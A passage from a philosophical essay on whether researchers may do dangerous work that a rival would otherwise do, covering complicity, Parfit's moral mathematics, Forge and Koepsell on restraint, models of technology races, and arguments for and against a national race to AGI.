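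The obvious reply is that George's refusal could harm other people. If the keener chemist develops a weapon sooner, or a deadlier one, there will be additional victims. It would be hard to explain to them why staying true to his convictions mattered more than their lives. Williams could answer that the keener chemist would be the one responsible for that harm, but this does not show that George should ignore harm he could partly prevent.

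Glover replies to Williams through a companion case, in which a traveller called Jim can save 19 of 20 captives from a firing squad by shooting one himself. Williams thought Jim should probably shoot, but that this was less obvious than a utilitarian would claim. He also argued that someone who treats his moral feelings as merely unpleasant experiences loses his integrity. Glover answers that people can discount a feeling without losing their integrity. Someone revolted by experiments on animals may consider the medical value of the experiments and decide that the first reaction was excessive. Moral feelings are also hard to tell apart from other feelings. An atheist who went to church as a child may still feel guilty about staying in bed on a Sunday.

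Finally, Glover doubts views like Williams's because they rely on the disputed doctrine that doing harm is worse than deliberately allowing the same harm. He also suspects that people confuse judging a decision with judging the person who makes it. We can admire a man who cannot bring himself to kill and still think he made the wrong choice.

Even if Williams is right about George, he has not refuted the permission premise, which is about whether someone may take the job. The appeal to integrity mainly shows that George may turn it down. It gives him a reason to refuse only because he objects to the research, so a chemist who doesn't object could accept without compromising her integrity. A slave trader who sees nothing wrong with slavery also keeps his integrity, so something else must make what he does wrong. The convictions of the chemist who joins to slow the work could support either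 choice, because she joins out of opposition to the programme.

### Harm that people do together

Derek Parfit looked for an answer that did not depend on the agent's own convictions. In *Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined two people who shoot a man at the same moment. Either shot alone would have killed him, so neither person made a difference to whether he lived. Parfit found it absurd to conclude that neither had acted wrongly. He argued that an act that harms nobody by itself can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm.

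*The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics Is Not about the Worth of Mere Participation* (Petersson, 2004) describes the mistake Parfit had in mind, which is to judge an act by its effects but count only what that act causes by itself. *Parfit and Moral Mathematics* (Shrader-Frechette, 1987) examines how Parfit applied similar reasoning to acts with imperceptible effects.

Parfit defined the group as the smallest one such that, if all its members had acted differently, nobody would have suffered the harm. This includes both gunmen and excludes bystanders. The definition is harder to apply to a replacement. Both gunmen fired, but the chemist who would have taken my job has made no weapon and may not know that the post exists. Preventing the weapon would require both of us to refuse, so the definition seems to put him in the group. But it would be odd to say that he and I together did harm when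 only I did the work. Parfit's view therefore needs the further claim that my act can be wrong because of what I did together with what someone else was merely willing to do.

The view fits the slave trade better, because many captains are trading at once, and the trade would end if they and everyone ready to replace them stopped. It also fits a large weapons laboratory whose staff are already at work. But it gives an awkward result for a chemist who joins that laboratory to slow it down. She is on the staff, but the others would do more harm without her, so she belongs to the group that does the harm only if we count her regardless of her effect on it.

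Elsewhere in the chapter, Parfit takes full account of replacement. Four people can save 100 trapped miners by standing on a platform whose weight raises a lift. I could be one of the four, or I could save ten other people elsewhere while a fifth person takes my place on the platform. If each rescuer gets credit for an equal share of the miners, I save 25 by joining, which looks better than saving ten. But the miners will survive either way, so if I join, ten other people die who could have been saved. Parfit concludes that we should reject this way of dividing the credit. The same reasoning applies to harm. A weapons scientist cannot calculate how much good his resignation would do by dividing the laboratory's expected victims by the number of its staff.

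Parfit later changed his mind about the group principle. In a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), he wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to appeal to the effects of what we do together. The draft defends act consequentialism, which assesses each act by its own consequences, and begins by distinguishing objective from subjective rightness. That distinction might help with the gunmen, because neither can be sure that the other will fire and hit. If each thinks there is a 90 per cent chance of that and is certain of his own aim, by firing he raises the man's chance of death from 90 to 100 per cent, which is a good reason not to fire. This reason gets weaker as he becomes more certain of the other gunman, and disappears when he is completely certain. The permission premise applies in exactly that situation, so a consequentialist who gives up the group principle has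 no objection left to the premise.

### Taking part

The philosopher Christopher Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that people are accountable for wrongs they take part in, even if their taking part makes no difference. One of his examples is the bombing of Dresden in 1945. Thousands of airmen took part, and no one airman's absence would have spared the city. Kutz holds each of them accountable for what they did together because each intended to do his part. This condition can be met even by someone who would have been replaced, so it applies to the slave trader even if rival captains would have taken his place. He works with a crew, investors and buyers to transport captives, and he intends his own part to contribute to that.

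Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), treat complicity as a matter of degree. They ask how bad the main wrong is, how responsible the person is for contributing to it, how much she contributes, and how far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose. They also hold that being complicit can be the right choice overall. Their account distinguishes the two test cases, since the trader contributes a great deal and wants the venture to succeed, while the chemist contributes as little as she can and wants the programme to fail. The chemist is still complicit, because she has to do some real work to keep her post, but she may be justified if she delays the programme enough.

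The philosopher Katz argues that a person can contribute to a harm without making a difference to it. If he is right, someone can be complicit in a harm that would have happened anyway. His example is consumers who buy from wrongdoers in a market so large that one purchase changes nothing. Each purchase, he argues, still helps to cause the harm. By the same reasoning, a chemist who makes a nerve agent has helped to cause the deaths that follow, even if a colleague would have made it instead. Katz accepts that each shopper's contribution may be too small to matter much. A researcher who makes a crucial discovery does not have that defence, because her contribution may be very large.

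Douglas uses a similar idea in his third doubt about the claim that scientists lack influence. Even if one scientist cannot affect the pace of discovery, she may have a reason not to join a collective that wrongfully enables misuse. He compares her to a consumer whose emissions make no significant difference to the climate but who, by emitting, joins a group that wrongfully changes it. In his example, a scientist who studies how to make the H5N1 influenza virus spread through the air adds little to the overall risk, but by doing the work she might become part of a group that adds a lot.

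Douglas concludes from this only that scientists may have to assess how others are likely to use their results. He does not say that they must refuse the work. It is unclear what makes separate researchers a collective. The members of a laboratory share a project, but two teams that have never heard of each other do not, and each may be trying to finish before anyone else. Kutz's account would not make either team accountable for the other's work. Douglas's looser description, of a group of scientists working on the same thing, would include both teams, but it is harder to see why sharing a research topic with strangers should make someone part of their wrongdoing.

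The complicity objection holds up better than the others when my replacement would do exactly what I would have done. If the same people will suffer whatever I do, my refusal does not harm them. Little then weighs against refusing except my salary, my curiosity and my hope of getting the credit, so even a weak reason not to take part can be enough. The objection is harder to defend when my replacement would be crueller or more zealous, because my refusal would then lead to harm that I could have prevented.

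### Do scientists have a duty to refuse?

The slave trader holds people captive, and each of them has a claim against whoever does this to them. That claim stands even if another captain is ready to take his place. Similarly, a burglar gains no right to my furniture if a second burglar is planning to take it. But a scientist who discovers how a virus works has not yet violated anyone's rights. To condemn her on similar grounds, we need a principle that connects her work to what other people later do with it.

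In *No Consolation For Kalashnikov*, the philosopher John Forge proposes the means principle, under which a person acts wrongly if she knowingly gives others the means of doing harm that cannot be justified. His subject is Mikhail Kalashnikov, who designed the AK-47 rifle to defend the Soviet Union and said in old age that he was distressed to see people use it against peaceful civilians. Forge argues that weapons researchers mainly produce designs, and that a design can outlast both the weapons made from it and the emergency that prompted it. For example, enthusiasts still build a type of catapult that defenders used at the siege of Syracuse in 212 BCE. A designer therefore cannot know that others will use her work only in wars she would support.

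Forge rejects the idea that a researcher can avoid this problem by designing only defensive weapons. A missile shield can protect a country from attack, but it can also stop the retaliation after that country has attacked someone else. Precision bombs can likewise help a pilot spare a hospital or hit it. In *The Morality of weapons research*, Forge treats the duty not to provide the means to harm as a professional duty of engineers, though not an absolute one. In his essay on Kalashnikov, he allows weapons research when there is an immediate threat of aggression. He suggests that researchers could then keep the patents and license them only until the threat has passed, but concedes that this may be utopian. An individual can at least leave when the reason for the work ends, as the physicist Joseph Rotblat did when he left the atomic bomb project.

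Forge's principle makes no exception for a weapon that someone else would design anyway. A defender of the permission premise will ask whom the designer protects by refusing. The exception that Forge does make raises a more serious difficulty. Weapons can take years to develop, so a country whose scientists wait for an immediate threat may start too late. In 1935, four years before the war, the physicist Leo Szilard, one of Forge's own examples, began pressing for research on whether an atomic bomb was possible. If the exception covers Szilard's early work, it must also cover many peacetime researchers who fear a future enemy. If it does not, Forge must accept that the least scrupulous countries may get a head start. This objection is weaker for a design that no enemy is known to want, because the designer then creates a lasting danger without answering an existing one.

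Forge has trouble excusing the chemist who joins a weapons programme to slow it down. If she does any useful work, she knowingly helps provide the means to harm. He could excuse her by comparing what the weapon would be with and without her, but then the designer who would be replaced if he refused could ask for the same comparison.

In *On Genies and Bottles*, David Koepsell (2009) argues for a duty of restraint that covers science more generally. He wants scientists to treat all of humanity as the subject of a dangerous experiment and to apply the principles of respect, beneficence and justice that protect human subjects in medical research. He calls "someone will do it eventually" a fallacy because, over an unlimited time, it would justify research into anything. In his view, someone who argues this way assumes that her own intentions are good, that others would make the discovery, and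 that she can contain what she finds. Such reasoning can also be self-reinforcing. After doctors had eradicated smallpox, the United States and the Soviet Union kept samples of the virus for research, and fear that someone might misuse it then became a reason to keep studying it.

Under Koepsell's rough test, a scientist can make a moral case for going ahead only if *L* + *P* is greater than *R*, where *L* is the likelihood that others will independently make and use the discovery, *P* is the potential benefit of investigating it now, and *R* is the risk of the research. One of his examples is ice-nine, a substance in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* that freezes all the water it touches.

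| Research | *L* | *P* | *L* + *P* | *R* | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice-nine | 99 | 0 | 99 | 100 | Refrain |
| Smallpox, after eradication | 70 | 10 | 80 | 90 | Refrain |

The test is much more favourable to the pre-emptive argument than Koepsell's talk of a fallacy suggests. If the likelihood of independent discovery in the smallpox example rose from 70 to 81, the total would be 91 and the research would pass. A project with a risk of 50, no benefit and a likelihood of 60 would also pass, because the formula counts the likelihood of rediscovery as a benefit. The formula also mixes a probability with an amount of harm, so the verdict can depend on the units chosen for harm. Koepsell calls the calculation crude, and risk, benefit and the likelihood of rediscovery are all sensible things to consider, but his duty of restraint is weakest when someone else is certain to make the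 discovery.

A careful defender of pre-emption can also reply that she claims a particular rival will succeed soon, whereas Koepsell's "fallacy" concerns the claim that somebody will succeed eventually. Koepsell largely grants this distinction, since he says the calculation changes if we know that a hostile state or terrorist group is experimenting with smallpox. His objection is stronger against another of his examples, a scientist who thinks of a way to double the power of a hydrogen bomb. Others will find it too, but perhaps not for at least five years, and a scientist who publishes cannot excuse the loss of those years by saying the discovery was inevitable.

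A more limited duty has wider support. In 2005 the InterAcademy Panel, a network of science academies, said that scientists should refuse research with "only harmful consequences for humankind". Academies from more than 60 countries endorsed the statement, according to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*. But very little research has only harmful consequences. Koepsell points out that even the fictional ice-nine, which freezes water at room temperature, would have a benefit, because people could skate in midsummer.

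### What the premise permits

If a rival would do exactly what I would do, a strict consequentialist permits me to do it, but the permission covers only what he would have done. If I finish a year earlier than he would have, train students in the method or publish a detail that he would have kept secret, I have changed the outcome and have to justify the change. If the harm would have come without me, so would the benefits, such as a cure or defence, and I cannot claim credit for them. The more closely his work would match mine, the less reason I have to do the research.

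The other views give a researcher less justification for doing work that someone else would do in exactly the same way. On the complicity view, she has a reason to refuse that her personal gains will seldom outweigh. Parfit's abandoned group principle would count against her joining others if their work together did harm. Forge would forbid her to design a weapon in peacetime, though his principle applies less clearly to research that only might help someone else design one. An appeal to integrity supports her refusal, but does not rule out the work for a colleague who has no objection to it. A rights-based view rules out the slave trade even if others would take over, but leaves open whether discovering something dangerous wrongs anyone.

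These views disagree less if the rival would do more harm than I would. A consequentialist may then tell me to go ahead, and someone worried about complicity has to weigh the lives she could save against her reason for refusing. Williams would still say that George may turn the job down, but George could no longer say that nobody would be worse off if he did. A researcher who argues that her rival would do more harm can no longer claim that her own choice makes no difference, and she has to show that the outcome would be better if she got there first.

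## Is it better to be first?

Being first is clearly an advantage if nobody else ever follows. A careful laboratory with sole knowledge of how to make a virus deadlier is less dangerous than a reckless one. But a researcher who uses the pre-emptive argument is claiming that her rivals are close behind, so if she is first, she will usually have the knowledge to herself only for a while. The first-discoverer premise depends on what she can do in that time and on whether her work helps her rivals catch up.

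The first discoverer can use her lead to build defences. If she finds out how an altered virus gets past a vaccine, she can start work on a drug before anyone releases the virus. A government that builds a weapon first can threaten to retaliate with it, which may deter a rival that builds one later. The first discoverer also controls publication for a while, as Esvelt's group did with its gene drive design. She may have more say in the rules, because regulators need advice from people who understand the technology, and a country that leads in the technology has something to offer in negotiations.

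These advantages don't come with every discovery. Deterrence doesn't prevent accidents, and it does little to stop a terrorist group with no territory to retaliate against. The first team controls publication only until a second team publishes. A six-month lead is of limited use if the defence takes five years to build.

Going first also has risks. The work may cause an accident, and rivals may steal the results or hire someone who knows them. Success shows rivals that the discovery is possible, and news of the programme may provoke them to start or speed up their own.

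### A worked comparison

The following example, again with invented figures, adds these harms to the earlier, simpler comparison. As before, the expected harm of abstaining is *p* × *R*, where *p* is the rival's chance of success without me and *R* is the harm if he alone has the discovery.

If I go ahead, I first incur a cost *A* for the accidents my own work may cause. The rival may still succeed after me, with probability *q*. If he fails, I alone have the discovery and the harm is *M*. If he succeeds, we both have it and the harm is *B*. The expected cost of pursuing the discovery is then:

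*A* + (1 − *q*) × *M* + *q* × *B*

Let *R* be 100, *A* 3, *M* 5 and *B* 40, and suppose the rival has a 60 per cent chance of succeeding once I have gone first. The expected loss from pursuing the discovery is 3 + 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 40, which is 29. The expected loss from abstaining is 100 × *p*, so going first is better only if the rival had more than a 29 per cent chance of succeeding without me. The table shows how the answer changes with *p* and *q*.

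| Rival's chance if I abstain (*p*) | Rival's chance if I go first (*q*) | Cost of abstaining | Cost of pursuing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 20 | 29 | Abstain |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 50 | 29 | Pursue |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 90 | 41.25 | Pursue |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 30 | 41.25 | Abstain |

The pre-emptive argument works in the third row, where the rival was very likely to succeed anyway and my success hardly helps him. It fails in the first row because the rival was unlikely to succeed without me, and in the fourth because my going first makes an unlikely rival success nearly certain. With these figures, going first is better if *p* is greater than 0.08 + 0.35 × *q*. That threshold is about 12 per cent if my success has no effect on the rival's chances (*q* = *p*), and 43 per cent if it makes his success certain (*q* = 1).

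The result also depends heavily on *B*. Setting *B* at 40 means assuming that the rival does much less harm when I have the discovery too. This may be reasonable for a weapon whose use I can deter, but it is less reasonable for a dangerous virus, because a second laboratory is a second place it could escape from. If *B* were 100, the expected harm from pursuing the discovery in the third row would be 98.25, and abstaining would be better even though the rival had a 90 per cent chance of succeeding.

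### Leaks and the pace of a leader

A leader can influence *q* through the size of its lead. Bostrom suggests that information may leak faster as the technological gap between two countries widens. In his example, weapons come in generations, and the leader can keep only about one generation beyond its enemy's level secret. If the leader introduces new generations faster, its lead stays the same size, but both countries reach more destructive weapons sooner.

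Suppose the enemy always copies each generation of weapons by the time the leader introduces the next. If the leader introduces a generation every ten years, it will reach the third after 30 years and have each to itself for ten years. If it introduces one every five years, it will reach the sixth in the same time, but have each to itself for only five years. It will still be one generation ahead, but it will have less time to prepare for the enemy's copy of each weapon, and the copied weapons will be more dangerous.

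Bostrom applies this to nuclear weapons, whose secrets famously leaked through Soviet espionage. A country that is far superior in conventional weapons may harm itself by rushing to invent a fission bomb long before its enemies could have done so. The same applies to a country that rushes to build a fusion bomb when it is confident of remaining superior in fission bombs.

A leader may also reach a point where the technology can't be improved further, and everyone else can then catch up. Bostrom suggests that the hydrogen bomb may be close to this limit for weapons meant to deter by mass destruction. He argues that a leader who wants to stay ahead for as long as possible might therefore advance only as fast as it must to keep an acceptable lead until it reaches the limit.

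In some cases a leader should not want the weapon at all. Bostrom's example is a weapon that destroys electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. The United States depends on electronics more than most countries, so its adversaries would benefit most if everyone had such weapons. In the worked comparison, *B* would be high for the United States even if it built the weapon first.

The slow strategy requires a leader to know that it is ahead and by how much, and to be able to speed up in time if a rival gains on it. A leader may lose its advantage if it underestimates a rival's secret programme, but if it always fears one, it will never think its lead is large enough to slow down. Countries that are level with their rivals or behind them can't use the strategy. For those that can, Bostrom's argument implies that a leader may be right to stay ahead and still have no good reason to go as fast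 as possible.

### Protective technologies first

A group worried about a rival's discovery can also work on something else that would make the discovery less harmful. This is part of differential technological development, Bostrom's policy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. It changes the order in which technologies arrive but doesn't require preventing the dangerous discovery forever, so it can be useful even if that discovery is inevitable.

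Suppose a group can either make the discovery or build a defence, but not both, and take the case above in which *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.95. The expected harm from going first is 41.25. If the group instead abstains and builds a defence that reduces the harm from a rival's discovery from 100 to 40, the expected harm is 36. Ignoring any risks from the defence itself, building it is the better choice as long as it reduces the harm from a rival's discovery to less than about 46.

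This option is available only if the group can build the defence without first making the discovery. Screening orders for synthetic DNA and cleaning indoor air can both protect people from many pathogens without anyone having to create the worst ones first. But developing a vaccine against a particular engineered virus may require having the virus. A researcher who says she needs dangerous knowledge to prepare for its misuse should therefore be able to explain why a broader defence would not be enough.

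It can also be hard to tell which technologies are protective. Forge's missile shield, for example, can help an aggressor as well as a victim. The same difficulty arises in AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that several writers want developers to favour kinds of AI that give defenders an advantage. They think this may be more feasible than restricting what AI can do, but say more research is needed on whether anyone can shift the balance this way.

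### What racing does to care

The worked comparison treats the harm from accidents as fixed, but people in a race may take more risks than they would working alone. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a mathematical model of several teams competing to create the first powerful AI. They say the model also applies to other technologies that give the winner a large advantage.

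Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team values a rival's success as much as its own if *e* is 0, and considers it as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

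Consider first the case in which no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. All the teams then face the same choice, and if they pick the same safety level, each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting another team win, so its expected gain is *ε* × *s* × *e*/*μ*. But it also makes a disaster more likely in the cases in which it would have won anyway, at a cost of *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost are equal when:

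*s* = *μ*/(*e* × *n*)

Safety cannot go above 1, so if the formula gives a higher number, the teams take every precaution. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, which means no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

The table gives the chance of a disaster according to their formulas when *μ* is 1. At that value, the most capable possible team leads the least capable by exactly as much as a team can gain by dropping all its precautions.

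| What teams know | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Less enmity always makes the race safer, and so does a technology in which skill counts for more and corner-cutting for less. More teams usually make it more dangerous, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill counts for a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. For example, if enmity is 0.5 and *μ* is 5, going from two teams to five reduces the chance of disaster from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent.

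The race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to compensate by taking risks. If every team's capability is public, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead over the second team allows.

These results weaken the argument for entering a race because the other teams seem careless. If a third team joins two that are competing with an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent in the no-information case, assuming the newcomer responds to the pressure as the others do. It could refuse to cut its precautions, but then it would be less likely to win. The model doesn't include teams that are inherently more careful, so it can't be used to estimate how much good such a team would do if it had a large enough lead to win safely.

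*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes two later models. In one, by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, splitting an industry among more competitors shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. In the other, by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms share the risk of a disaster and can race indefinitely only if that risk is low. The firms find it harder to hold back when they can't see each other's capabilities, which seems to conflict with the finding by Armstrong and colleagues that ignorance makes a race safer. The results may differ because Armstrong and colleagues model teams that choose their precautions once, whereas firms that hold back over a long period need to see whether the other is doing the same.

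Competition seems to affect the quality of real research too. Hill and Stein also used the protein structure records discussed earlier to test whether competition led scientists to rush, since the data bank includes objective measures of each structure's quality. They found that competition was strongest for the most promising proteins, and that scientists finished those structures faster and to a lower standard. The effect was weaker among researchers in large publicly funded consortia, who had less to gain from publishing first. This suggests that the race for credit caused at least part of the decline in quality, and that the difficulty of studying important proteins doesn't fully explain it. A poor protein structure rarely endangers anyone, so the study is better evidence that races reduce care than that they cause disasters.

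### An experiment with paired competitors

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied how people behave in a simple race. Their experiment builds on a model in *To regulate or not* (2019), in which developers who ignore safety move faster but risk setting themselves back. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the task, and paired them as companies developing a technology.

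In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half. Choosing Unsafe also paid more immediately, earning 2.4 units against a Safe opponent and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. Every race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize.

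A winner could still lose everything in a setback. The chance of one rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. Even when the maximum was 90 per cent, players had a strong incentive to choose Unsafe once. In a nine-round race, two players who always chose Safe would tie and earn 59 units each. If one of them chose Unsafe just once, she would win outright with a 10 per cent risk of a setback, and her expected earnings would be about 99. If she chose Unsafe every time, she would expect only about 12, because her risk of a setback would be 90 per cent.

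The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and that their general attitudes to risk would affect their choices. The results supported neither prediction. They added the 10 per cent group after the first results came in. Players in that group appear to have chosen Unsafe somewhat more often than the others, although one figure caption gives the opposite result.

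They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that people responded to their opponents' choices. The odds that a participant would choose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had chosen it in the previous round. People who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to choose it more often later.

The paper takes its title from the effect of falling behind, but the evidence for that effect is weaker. After both players chose Safe in a round, those further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe, though this result was statistically significant only when the analysis controlled for first-round choices. Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. All these patterns come from exploratory analysis, and the researchers warn against reading them as cause and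 effect.

Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much more carefully people would have behaved without one. Participants also put only themselves at risk, whereas much of the harm from dangerous research would fall on other people. The experiment still gives some support to the worry that one competitor's shortcuts encourage another's. If so, a researcher who cuts corners to stay ahead may make her rival's work more dangerous as well as her own.

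### The race to artificial general intelligence

The dispute about artificial general intelligence (AGI) applies the first-discoverer premise to whole countries. Some people believe that a country, most often the United States, should put speed first in AI development so that it reaches AGI before its competitors. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify four assumptions behind this view:

1. It is technically possible to build AGI soon.
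2. A country that controls AGI while its competitors do not will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate the world.
3. A country's security and prosperity depend on who gains that advantage.
4. At least one other country is racing to AGI or is likely to start.

These assumptions concern national self-interest. A moral case for racing also requires the claim that the world would be better off if this particular country won. Many supporters argue this by comparing a democracy with an authoritarian state that might use AGI to make its rule permanent.

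Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also set out three supporting arguments. The first is that AGI could cure diseases and increase wealth, so people would benefit from having it sooner. The second is that researchers may need advanced systems to learn how to align AI, which means making it act as its users or designers intend, in which case slowing AI would slow safety work too. The third is that AI may begin to speed up AI research, in what researchers call an intelligence explosion, and that AGI and a decisive advantage could soon follow.

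The best argument for racing is that a large lead leaves time for safety work. In June 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". Rendall and colleagues report that he thought the United States could use up part of its lead if necessary, for example by doing extra alignment work during an intelligence explosion, and then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength. If the most dangerous stage calls for six months of safety work, a country that is a year ahead can stop to do it and still be first, but a country that is two months ahead cannot.

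The model by Armstrong and colleagues gives this argument some support. When every team's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by its enmity towards the other teams, up to a maximum of 100 per cent. With an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.2 produces a safety level of 20 per cent and a lead of 0.6 produces 60 per cent. But the model assigns each team its capability at the start. A real country has to create its lead by investing, and its rivals can respond by investing more. If both sides double their efforts and the lead doesn't grow, they reach the dangerous stage sooner and the leader can't be any more cautious than before.

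A lead also has to last long enough to use. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. This gap does not measure how many months one country is behind the other, and copying a leading system may be easier than overtaking it. But copying may be enough to remove the breathing space Aschenbrenner wants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a rival could steal the leading model. They put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale of cybersecurity, and only level five would reliably keep out the most determined operations by well-resourced states.

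They also doubt that a slight lead would bring a decisive advantage. A country with very advanced AI might be able to dominate one with today's AI but not one that is a single step behind. An intelligence explosion could turn a small lead into a large one, but they reply that such rapid development would also make people more likely to lose control of the systems, and a country can't use a system it doesn't control to dominate anyone.

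Even a country with a lasting lead has to be willing to use that lead to make AI safer. Rendall and colleagues, two of whom also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, observe that the Trump administration has announced that it wants global dominance in AI but has shown little concern about alignment. AI developers' conditional promises to pause raise the same doubt about willingness. Rendall and colleagues also object that a monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator take power inside the United States. A rival might also go to war before the leading country could impose its safety regime, though they see reasons to doubt this because both China and the United States have nuclear weapons.

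Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that alignment research may need advanced systems, but they think racing would leave less time to use them. If development went twice as fast, researchers would have half as long to study each generation before the next replaced it. Tests for dangerous abilities would also lose much of their value if competition prevented developers from stopping when they found a danger.

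Some dangers would remain even if AGI were aligned. A group could use an obedient AGI to seize power, or people could gradually hand over so many decisions to AI that they lost control of their institutions. Preventing these outcomes would require laws and international agreements, which take time to make, and faster AI research can do little to speed them up.

They also worry about nuclear war. Better intelligence could help a country locate its enemy's submarines and missiles, which would make a first strike more tempting. AI could also shorten the time leaders have to decide whether an attack is real. Rendall and colleagues note that the political scientist James Fearon is less worried, because he thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligent AI. Even if he is right, a government that feared a first strike might act on that fear.

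Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise their case by changing a country's payoffs step by step. The third row has the payoffs used earlier. Again, the order of the numbers matters, but their exact values matter little.

| Stage of the argument | Neither races | Only this country races | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After adding the risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
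| After doubting the decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. The last row is a stag hunt, in which each country does best by holding back if it expects the other to do the same. With that row's numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too, assuming the rival's choice doesn't depend on its own.

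In every row, however, a country that knows its rival will race gets 0 by holding back and more by racing (2 in the first row and 1 in the others). Supporters of racing can accept most of the objections and still rely on this. They can say that if the rival is going to create most of the danger anyway, joining the race adds only a little more and reduces the chance that the rival dominates everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They think such certainty is unrealistic, partly because a country can deter its rival or offer to cooperate.

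Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum examine one proposal for deterrence, in which states threaten to sabotage any project that comes close to superintelligence. This could delay a rival without another state having to get there first. But algorithms and hardware would continue to improve, and developers might eventually no longer need the large data centres that are easiest to attack. If sabotage and cyberattacks stopped working, states would have to threaten missile strikes, which would risk nuclear escalation. They therefore regard deterrence as uncertain and at best temporary, and prefer cooperation.

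If a rival is certain to race, whether a country should join depends on how much danger a second racer adds. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team with no competitors would win whatever it did, so it would have no reason to neglect safety until a second team entered. In reality, a lone developer might still be reckless because it underestimates the danger, and stopping it from winning could then be worth some additional risk. But if a disaster would be worse than the rival's victory, and joining the race would make a disaster much more likely, the country could do better by staying out.

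## Does restraint work only when it is widely adopted?

Restraint can delay a discovery even when only some laboratories adopt it, because a discovery usually takes longer when two groups are looking for it than when ten are. Preventing the discovery permanently does require wide adoption, since a single group is enough to make it. Some people use the claim that restraint works only when widely adopted to argue that one laboratory's restraint is pointless, and others use it to argue that laboratories should agree to stop together. Both groups assume that restraint achieves very little until nearly everyone joins, which overlooks the delay that partial restraint can cause.

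### How much delay partial restraint buys

An invented example shows how large the delay might be. Suppose *n* groups independently seek the same dangerous result, each with a constant discovery rate of 10 per cent a year. Their rates add, so the average wait until one succeeds is 10/*n* years. The chance that at least one succeeds within *t* years is 1 − e^(−0.1*nt*).

| Groups still working | Average wait | Time added by the last group to stop | Chance of discovery within five years |
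|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 year | – | 99% |
| 9 | 1.11 years | 40 days | 99% |
| 5 | 2 years | 4 months | 92% |
| 2 | 5 years | 20 months | 63% |
| 1 | 10 years | 5 years | 39% |

The first of the ten groups to drop out delays the discovery by only about 40 days, while the ninth delays it by five years. If the tenth stops too, nobody makes the discovery. Each group that drops out therefore adds more delay than the one before, so the claim that restraint depends on wide adoption is partly correct. But restraint has an effect well before nearly everyone has joined, since the wait can double when five of the ten groups abstain.

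Groups are rarely equal, so which ones stop can matter more than how many do. Suppose a leading group has a discovery rate of 55 per cent a year and nine smaller ones have 5 per cent each, so the average wait is still one year. The wait grows by 19 days if a small group stops and by more than 14 months if the leader does. A leading laboratory therefore usually can't claim, as a minor one plausibly can, that its restraint would change little.

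The calculation fails if a newcomer replaces the group that stops. If an eleventh group starts work as soon as one of the ten stops, there is no delay, and if it needs a year to get going, the delay falls from 40 days to about 24. The delay also shrinks if the scientists who lose their project take their skills to a rival.

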